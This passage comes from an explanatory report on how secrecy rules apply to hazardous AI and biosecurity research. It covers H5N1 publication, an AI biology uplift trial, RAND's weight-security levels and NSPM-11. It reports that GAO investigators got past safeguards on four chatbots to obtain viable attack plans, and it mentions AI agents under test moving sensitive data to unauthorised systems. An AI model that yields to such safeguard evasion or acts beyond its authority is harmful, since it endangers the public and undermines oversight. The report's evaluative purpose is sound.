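Laboratory trials are more exposed. A trial that asked novices to recreate an extinct virus couldn't receive federal money at all. A milder design might need the board's review, which should take no more than 90 days where practicable. That is a long time in this field. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a co-author of the trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, says that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)

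The policy can also cover privately funded research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must assess all its research in the field and report any privately funded gain-of-function work each year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, though refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

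The policy is much looser about publication. It doesn't generally require government approval of manuscripts, but a funded project's risk plan can limit information sharing, and those limits can become terms of the grant. The policy's definition of serious harm explicitly includes an information hazard, so reviewers have a basis for asking a team to withhold transcripts. A team that agreed might then lose the export exemption for fundamental research, as the Boston team probably did.

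Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research continues until they do and the review system is in place.

The select-agent rules, which the new policy leaves unchanged, control who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The rules govern materials, so a chatbot transcript about a listed pathogen isn't a select agent. Contracts can still restrict such transcripts. A developer that gives evaluators a model without its usual filters can set conditions on what they publish, and an agency that commissions a study can designate some of the results as CUI.

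### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to withhold part of a biology paper took place in 2011 and 2012. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

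In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that both journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not require this. The full details were supposed to go to scientists and health officials who needed them, for instance to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. *Science* agreed to cooperate only if there was a workable plan for sharing the details with them.

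Nobody produced a plan for sharing the details of the H5N1 studies selectively. Officials would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, including those in the countries where the virus was circulating, and who would vet them. Many people had already seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September. Selective sharing could also have required export licences for many of the foreign scientists it was meant to help, and a federal agency that kept the full papers might have had to release them under FOIA.

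In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again in late March, read revised manuscripts and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest.

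The board's reversal is weak evidence that its original fear was wrong. The revised Fouchier paper did clear up a common misunderstanding by stating that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. But the board was also choosing between full publication and a system for restricted publication that didn't exist. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. Outsiders couldn't judge how much the classified briefing had influenced the decision.

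### A laboratory trial with harmless materials

A research team can avoid much of this problem by making the experiment less dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested five skills useful for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used a virus that doesn't cause disease, a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, and human cells that had tested negative for pathogens. The team also kept the tasks separate, so no participant carried a product from one step to the next. These choices made the trial safer and easier to publish, but less realistic. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that the stand-in virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

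Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to LLMs multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.4. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes 1, or no effect.

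The trial was too small to establish whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The expected completion rates for the core tasks were 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the LLM group. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It provides fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect. It also provides limited evidence about the stronger models that have appeared since.

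Zhang and colleagues had found much greater uplift, but their participants only had to give correct answers, while Hong's had to keep cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to forecast the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% completion without LLMs and 27% with them. Recording predictions in advance is an easy check on secret or sensitive research, because it shows whether a result was surprising without revealing how anyone did the work.

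### What readers of the trial could check

| Material | Public? | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and analysis plan | Yes, registered before the team knew which results came from which group | Whether the team changed its main test to suit the results |
| Number of successes in each group | Yes | The main significance test, which anyone can recalculate |
| Analysis code | Yes | Whether the calculations follow the described method |
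| Success criteria, with later changes | Yes | How demanding each task was |
| Participants' conversations with the models | Not listed among the available data | Whether the models gave bad advice or participants misused good advice |
| The advisory board's reasoning | No | Whether the board asked for anything to be cut |

One of the disclosed changes came after the trial, when the team lowered the standard for success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. The team made this change before it knew who had been in which group, so it couldn't have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

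Public definitions also let readers spot small discrepancies. The paper reports that the LLM group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, while Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17. The paper lists 22 steps, so the summary probably used a shorter list.

The participants' conversations with the models are the most important missing data. The paper reports that the models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. If better questions would have produced correct answers, people who learn to ask them could gain much more than the trial suggests. METR considers this possible and notes that 40% of the participants with LLMs never uploaded a photograph to the model. Releasing the full conversations might be unwise, but a few approved reviewers could read a sample and report how often the model, rather than the user, was at fault.

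Such reviewers matter more when a study is hard to repeat. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. It limits this proposal to models whose release a company can reverse, since a later trial can't help if the weights are already public.

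### Benchmarks and system cards

Most of those quicker tests are benchmarks, and their designers have to decide whether to publish the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Its creators published the scores and described their method but kept the questions private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep developers from training on them. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Outsiders can compare scores from different models, but they have to trust that the questions are sound and the official answers correct.

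In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published all 3,668 multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make this safe, they wrote questions about knowledge that is related to dangerous work or comes before it, and left out the most hazardous knowledge. Experts screened the questions for sensitive material, and the team checked them against US export rules before release.

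The WMDP benchmark is public, so anyone can check it for mistakes, and researchers have used it widely to test "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. But its questions cover only harmless related knowledge, so it can't detect whether a model has lost that knowledge and kept some of the dangerous kind. Developers can also train on the published questions. A private set of harder questions, run by a trusted group, would be a useful addition.

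Developers report biological results in the system cards that accompany their models, usually giving scores and a general description but not the tasks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 can be compared with the laboratory trial, whose participants could use the same model. Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, and applied them as a precaution.

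The higher figure is consistent with the laboratory result, because a good written plan is only part of the work. But readers of the card couldn't see the plans or the full marking scheme, so they couldn't judge how much of the improvement would matter in practice. Anthropic could have had outside experts re-mark some of the plans and published how often they agreed with the original scores, which would have revealed nothing dangerous.

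### Different levels of access

The H5N1 board wanted a way to give sensitive details only to people with a good reason to see them. A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 used one. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, found that the software DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders often missed harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, the team worked privately with the makers of the software to improve it. The updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work.

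The paper describes the problem and the fix. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into levels by hazard. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and those approved sign an agreement on its use. The arrangement includes funding to keep the service running and a way to release material that no longer needs protection.

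Several things made this easier than it would have been for H5N1. The main users are DNA companies and screening specialists, a much smaller group than the laboratories and health agencies that track influenza. A private organisation holds the files, so no one can request them from it under FOIA. The authors also planned the system before publication, whereas officials in 2012 were trying to invent one while two journals waited.

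The arrangement also has weaknesses. Critics without an institutional affiliation may find it hard to get access, and someone who finds an error may not be able to explain it fully in public. The nonprofit could reduce both problems by publishing how many requests it refuses and why, and by letting approved users publish their conclusions without asking permission. The project also had an advantage over many AI safety studies because the people most affected could fix the flaw.

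### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, made a simpler division in a report on attacks with explosives and attacks on the electricity grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives the report's title as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. GAO dated the report October 16, 2026, and released it on November 18.

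In the spring, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and tried two of the chatbots on each type of attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), safeguards activated on all four, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. GAO published these findings but withheld the prompts, the attack instructions and the name of the chatbot behind each plan.

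Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge of the work, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing anything (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). He thought silence would be "putting your head in the sand". The public can't obtain the prompts through FOIA, because it doesn't cover GAO, which is part of Congress.

GAO asked specialists to check details of the chatbots' plans that readers couldn't check themselves. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.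 GAO called the plans "largely viable" but didn't claim that a real attack would succeed.

GAO sensibly withheld the prompts from the public, but withholding too much from the developers is harder to defend. In a letter printed with the report, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI was able to rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. It said the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but no independent party has confirmed this. GAO could repeat the test itself and publish only the change in the refusal rate.

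Some of the report's limits come from the study's design rather than from secrecy. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO had no comparison group, so readers couldn't answer that even with the complete prompts. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was beyond the scope of its work. It also agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the products.

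OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what investigators had added. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans. GAO could answer this objection without publishing any instructions by stating how many steps in each plan came from the chatbot, how many came from elsewhere, and how many the specialists had to correct.

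## Research on protecting model weights

GAO's investigators had to get past the safeguards on four chatbots, but a thief who copied a model's weights could run it elsewhere without any filters or monitoring. Researchers therefore list the ways thieves could reach the weights, grade attackers by their resources and design defences for each grade. Most of this work now uses the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

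RAND focused on weights because they concentrate so much value in one file. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, since a frontier model fills terabytes, while an engineer can remember a design and reveal it in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the method to those ideas.

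### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees, and sorted attackers into five grades. Experts then helped to score each kind of theft from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for how feasible it would be for each grade of attacker.

These scores largely determine which defences appear at each level. If a kind of theft scores above 1 for the third grade of attacker but not for the second, measures against it first appear at the third level. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. Eight kinds of theft are probably infeasible for the three weakest grades of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

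| Level | Whom it should stop | One measure it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeping weights on servers only, never on staff devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
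| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking services | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for models in live use | 8 |

RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are informed proposals that nobody has tested against the attackers they are meant to stop.

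The SL4 limit on outgoing data would make it much slower to steal a model. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. If hardware limited the connection to 100 kilobytes per second, copying would take 116 days, and the thief would have to stay undetected throughout. Some of RAND's experts objected that such limits would hinder legitimate work too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs, with the aim of slowing covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

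### Where companies and standards stand

Developers rarely say which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate the level because it was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which would fall short of SL2. In its follow-up on algorithmic ideas, RAND says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, but this is a guess that isn't based on an audit.

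Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that private investment could take a developer to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies. The task force is more ambitious and wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

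These timetables are hard to reconcile, since five years from the task force's founding in March 2025 is already 2030. The slower estimate seems more believable because the draft depends on things that don't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and chipmakers' commercial designs don't defend against physical attacks. Nor can anyone reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has planted to sabotage a model.

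The two groups are not fully independent. Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo work at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and both appear in the draft standard's acknowledgements. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, is a senior author of Gekker's paper. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, and RAND asked outside reviewers to look for bias.

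Their case for government help doesn't depend on who makes it, though. Each extra layer of security costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company. Sella Nevo likewise argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem.

### Which tier each result falls into

| Output | Usual treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
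| Categories of attack, security levels and draft standards | Published | They describe general methods and help every defender |
| A company's actual configuration and test results | Voluntary secrecy | They could guide an attacker, and may also be commercially valuable |
| A vulnerability report that an agency receives or commissions | CUI, if a registry category fits | The government holds the report or paid for it |
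| What a foreign intelligence service can do | Often classified | Disclosure could reveal how American agencies found out, or tools they use themselves |

The weights themselves are normally a trade secret, although Commerce briefly put some of them on the export-control list.

A company can adopt the safeguards for classified or controlled unclassified information (CUI) without holding any. RAND's SL3 includes the security standard that contractors use for CUI, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those for SCIFs, the secure rooms used for such intelligence. They replace "classified information" with a category of their own, government clearances with private vetting, and the official who accredits the site with a company security manager. A developer that followed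 the draft would have something close to a SCIF containing no government secrets, and the company alone would set the rules for who could learn what was inside.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an example of voluntary secrecy. Anthropic redacted the public version and says the internal one contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses, but it doesn't say which reason applies to which omission. The report is mainly about misuse by people with ordinary access, but it also describes theft of Anthropic's model weights as an unlikely way for attackers to get weapons advice. Outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing how well Anthropic protects the weights.

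### Learning from classified intelligence

Anyone designing defenses against the strongest attackers needs to know what those attackers can do, and will underestimate the threat by relying on published incidents. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND partly corrected for this by including a few attack methods because several experts vouched for them, though the evidence wasn't public.

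Data centre designers still need more than a list of methods. Computers give off faint electronic signals, and the designers need to know from how far away a foreign service could read them. If they underestimate the distance, the shielding won't work, and if they overestimate it, they may waste a great deal of money. Someone in an intelligence agency may know the distance but be unable to tell them.

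An agency can brief the few company employees who hold clearances. Those employees can steer decisions, but they can't explain their reasons to uncleared colleagues, who may understand the system better. Gekker and colleagues suggest clearing more AI staff, or running parts of the government's background check without granting a clearance. These partial checks could help a company detect spies, but they wouldn't entitle anyone to receive classified information.

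Agencies can also turn what they know into sanitised requirements, which specify what engineers must build but not why. The draft SL5 standard already relies on some of these. Under the NSA's "Rule of Two", a connection between sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. An engineer can comply without learning which flaws the NSA knows about.

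Thiergart and colleagues think the SCIF rules may need a new version for AI data centres, but engineers who don't know a rule's purpose can't tell whether a cheaper design would serve that purpose equally well.

In joint testing, a government team attacks the company's defences and reports what needs fixing. Gekker and colleagues say the team would have to protect its own tools and the company's systems while still giving useful advice. Those aims can conflict, because naming the faulty component may reveal how the team got in. Joint testing is probably the most useful of these routes, since it examines the real system. But if the team fails to get in, that shows only that this team couldn't do it with the tools it was willing to risk exposing.

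### What NSPM-11 directs

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Defense and Energy Secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include":

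- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

The memorandum therefore requires agencies to seek partnerships, which may cover data-centre security among other things. The Congressional Research Service makes the instruction sound firmer, saying that the memorandum directs officials to work with industry to enhance the security of data centres. The memorandum sets no security level and does not oblige any company to take part, and the instruction depends on available funding. The memorandum also orders a plan for highly secure computing facilities, but these are for the government's own use.

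Two other provisions of the memorandum could produce sanitised requirements. Agencies must write baseline AI security practices, which they are expected to publish after review. They must also write standard test methods, which may be partly classified. Both are meant for national security agencies, though companies could copy whatever becomes public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies have further instructions about data centres.

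Government help may also depend on a company's relations with the administration. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute like Anthropic's might therefore keep a contract for sharing threat intelligence only under a temporary waiver, even though foreign intelligence services would still be trying to steal from it.

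The 120 days ended on October 3, and there seems to be no public account of any resulting partnership on data-centre security. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) describes talks between the NSA and developers in August, but these were about the agency's wish for "access to all the models". On October 20 the NSA (2026) announced public guidance from its Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the renamed AI Security Center. The guidance gives ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents under test do things their users didn't intend, such as moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems. It is a useful precedent for publishing practical advice from an agency that keeps most of its knowledge secret, though it isn't aimed at foreign spies.

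### Do secret defences add safety?

Companies hide their security arrangements because the details could help a thief. Cryptographers have long worked from a different principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is quicker to replace than a whole design. Openness also lets outsiders point out flaws.

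RAND partly follows this principle. At SL3, a company gives an elite outside team its design and code before asking them to break in, and the company must assume that some attackers have studied the system for longer than its developers. The limit on outgoing data remains effective under that assumption, because a thief who knows about the limit can't make the data move faster.

Other measures do need secrecy. At SL3, RAND recommends honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. An intruder who knows where they are will avoid them. At SL4, RAND tells companies to designate which details of their weight security are sensitive. Secrecy is then one of several layers of security, and the others have to work without it.

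The extra layer of a secret design probably helps most against criminals. They have to spend time exploring an unfamiliar system, which may set off an alarm, and they can pick an easier target instead. It helps less against a state that can bribe an employee or get its own agent hired, so companies that want protection from states have the least reason to rely on it.

Openness also has limits, because an open design gets safer only if competent people examine it and users install the fixes. OpenSSL is widely used encryption software whose code anyone can read, yet attackers reportedly exploited its Heartbleed flaw for months before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Many systems stayed vulnerable long after a fix was available.

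Secrecy is therefore most useful for things that a company can change or that soon go out of date, such as keys, the positions of decoys and flaws awaiting a fix. It is much less useful for the basic architecture, which many employees have to know and which may take years to rebuild. A developer could publish the security level it is designing for, how many independent layers of protection it has, and whether its testers saw the design and code. A capable attacker would learn little from this. The main exception is a company well short of its target, since admitting the gap could attract thieves before the company closes it.

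## Placing a project in a tier and what the placement costs

Work on weight security can produce a public standard, a trade secret, a CUI report and a classified briefing within the same year. A team planning hazardous research has to sort its material by tier in advance, because the tier determines who may take part, when they can start and what they may publish.

### Five questions

A team can ask these questions, in this order, about each thing it expects to receive or produce:

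1. Does it concern nuclear weapons or the production of their materials? If so, it may be Restricted Data, whoever pays for the work.
2. Does it draw on classified sources, or is the team producing it for an agency that classifies such results?
3. Does a contract or grant make it CUI?
4. Does it contain controlled technology that a foreign national will see?
5. If none of these applies, does the team want to withhold it anyway?

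The nuclear question comes first because the nuclear rules apply even to a team that has no agreement with the government, and because an uncleared team can't answer the question alone. A team in doubt should ask the Energy Department before querying any model.

A team that answers yes to one of the first three questions still has to answer the rest, because a CUI report can also contain controlled technology. A yes to the last question can change the answer to the fourth, because a team that decides to withhold a protocol may lose the export exemption for fundamental research. The team then has to check again who can see the protocol.

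### An invented project

Suppose a university team of eight has a federal grant to find out how much a commercial AI model would help someone attack a water utility, grow a dangerous pathogen or design a nuclear weapon. Five members are US citizens, one of them born in Taiwan. The other three are a Brazilian with permanent residency, and an Indian and a South Korean on work visas. They plan to keep everything in one shared folder and write one report.

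The answer to the first question is probably yes for the nuclear part. The team wants to ask the model about weapon components, and nobody in the group has the clearance or the training to recognise Restricted Data in an answer. Anything one member saved in the folder would reach all eight, including three foreign nationals.

For the cyber part, the agency has offered a Secret list of the industrial controllers that a foreign hacking group has been probing, so that the team can test the model on those controllers. The list can't go in an ordinary folder, and a report that reveals its contents would also be Secret. The grant also makes the team's reports of unpatched software flaws CUI.

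The biology part first raises a problem at the fourth question. Transcripts might contain an unpublished step for producing a pathogen on the Commerce Department's control list, and the two members on visas would see them. The Brazilian member could read the transcripts, because export law treats permanent residents like citizens. The team also wants to leave these transcripts out of its paper, which weakens any claim that they are exempt as fundamental research.

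If the team keeps the project together, the strictest rule that applies to any part applies to the whole. The folder moves to a classified computer system, the three foreign nationals leave the project, and the five Americans wait for clearances before doing even the harmless work. The team would still need the Energy Department to score the nuclear answers.

### Splitting the project

The team can avoid most of these restrictions by dividing the work according to what each piece would reveal.

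| Part | Tier | Who can work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests on a fictional utility, built from public manuals | None, though the team delays publishing new flaws until vendors fix them | All eight |
| The same tests on the controllers in the agency's list | Classified | Americans with clearances |
| Flaw reports that the grant requires | CUI | All eight, unless the agency bars foreign nationals |
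| Biology tests with a harmless stand-in, published in full | None | All eight |
| Transcripts about the listed pathogen | Export controls and voluntary secrecy | The five Americans and the Brazilian |
| Published facts about reactors, medicine and arms control, to see whether the model refuses harmless questions | None | All eight |
| Questions about weapon design | Classified, as possible Restricted Data | Reviewers at NNSA, if it agrees |

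The whole team can now start on three of the seven parts. Only the two members who will use the agency's list need a clearance, so the Americans who don't get one can still contribute.

Splitting the project creates its own problems. The fictional utility may be easier to attack than a real one, so its results could mislead. To check this, the two cleared members could run the same model on both networks and ask the agency for permission to publish only the difference in success rates. The team also has to be careful when it recombines the parts, because a table linking the model's abilities to named utilities might be classified even if each entry is harmless on its own.

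Those two members will depend on the agency's classification guide to know what they can tell the other six. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an inspection of nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. All but one were deficient in some way, and two failed to give a classification level for each element of information. These findings are a reason to read the guide before accepting the list.

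If the two cleared members also write the open papers, they may have to submit drafts for pre-publication review. Agencies told ISOO that the equivalent of 58 full-time staff worked on such reviews across the government. Having other members write them would be simpler, but the team would then lose the advice of the people who know most about real attacks.

### The same project in each tier

The table shows what would happen if one tier covered the entire project.

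| | Classified | CUI | Export-controlled | Voluntary secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must leave? | All three foreign nationals, and any American who doesn't get a clearance | Nobody, unless the agency bars foreign nationals | The Indian and the South Korean, unless they get licences | Nobody, unless the team restricts access |
| How long before work starts? | About six and a half months on average for a Secret clearance and eight for Top Secret, plus any wait for the university's own clearance | As long as it takes to secure the computers | No wait for six members; the other two need licences first | As long as it takes to agree on rules |
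| What equipment and rooms? | Approved rooms, and authorised computers that can run the model | Computers that meet the federal standard for CUI | Files and screens that the two can't see | Whatever the team chooses |
| What can the team publish? | What reviewers clear, perhaps only a summary | Unmarked parts, and marked parts once the agency releases them | Success rates, and anything else it is willing to make fully public | Whatever it chooses |
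| Who can repeat the work? | Cleared teams with a need to know | Teams to which the agency gives the material | Americans and permanent residents with the files, and licensed foreigners | Anyone the team approves, or anyone who starts again from scratch |

Classification imposes the heaviest burden in almost every row. CUI can be nearly as burdensome for a small group that has to rebuild its computer systems. Voluntary secrecy places little burden on the team, but it can be as much of an obstacle as classification for an outsider who wants to check the work.

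### Who has to leave

The invented team is fairly typical of American AI research. A 2019 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people born abroad made up more than half of the US AI workforce and around two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees.

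Birthplace is a poor guide to who would lose access, though. Four of the eight team members were born abroad, but classification excludes three and export controls affect only two. The naturalised American can apply for a clearance. The share of AI researchers whom classification would exclude is therefore lower than CSET's figure for people born abroad, but birthplace data aren't enough to calculate the difference.

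Researchers' origins matter too, because export rules and security vetting are stricter for some countries than for others. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* looked at leading AI researchers in the United States who had been born or educated abroad. The most common places of origin were China (50 researchers) and India (14). In September 2022, 87% of the group still had a US affiliation.

In a newer study, Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers followed a similar group for longer. They tracked 675 authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted in 2019, using the country of their first degree as a rough proxy for origin. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the 100 Chinese researchers who had been at US institutions were still working at a US institution. A rule that excludes Chinese nationals would therefore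 mostly affect people who have built their careers in the United States, although some may since have become citizens or permanent residents.

### How long clearances take

In September 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, gave its latest figures for how long contractor clearances take. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days, and the decision again took longer than the investigation.

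Some published figures are lower because they measure different things. Until recently the agency counted only the fastest 90% of cases, as in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, reports the fastest 90% for the whole government. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives still lower figures, which cover only the investigation.

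| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, whole process, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractor staff, whole process, fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Investigation alone, fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

The top row is the best guide for a university team working under contract, because the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). The averages may also be less precise than they look. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, noticed that the council first reported 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter and later reported 92 for the same quarter without mentioning the change.

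A team that needs everyone cleared has to wait for the slowest clearance. A few very slow cases can pull the average up, so that more than half of applicants finish within the average time. Suppose 70% do. If the cases are independent, the chance that all five Americans finish within that time is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. For the two members who need clearances after the split, it is 49%.

The wait is shorter for people who can start work on a preliminary decision, which the Performance Accountability Council estimates is about 80% of those going through vetting. But only about half of agencies supplied data, and the estimate covers all kinds of vetted jobs, so it doesn't measure how many people can read classified information early. Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much quicker, because DCSA takes about two days to approve a move within the Defense Department. The team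 would have a smaller pool to choose from, though, and specialists in both AI and biology are presumably rare in it.

Getting access to compartmented intelligence can add a further delay. Industry members of NISPPAC, the committee through which contractors and officials discuss industrial security, complained that inefficiencies in nominating people for such access had gone unresolved for more than a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

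### Rooms, computers and public money

The same committee heard that small defence contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work more cheaply by using a service provider's computer systems than by building their own facilities. This would suit two people testing one model for a few weeks. It would help less if the provider's machines couldn't run a frontier model or the developer refused to install one there.

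The cost to taxpayers is harder to establish. In its report for fiscal 2017, ISOO estimated that the classification system cost over $18.39 billion a year, according to the announcement that infoDOCKET (2018) reproduced. Its fiscal 2024 report gives no comparable total, but it does list what agencies said they spent on clearance investigations: $1.5 billion in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO doesn't know whether spending changed that much or agencies changed how they counted it. An official deciding whether to classify the team's project therefore has no reliable figure for what classification usually costs, and the published figures don't include losses to researchers elsewhere.

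### Secret patents in the Second World War

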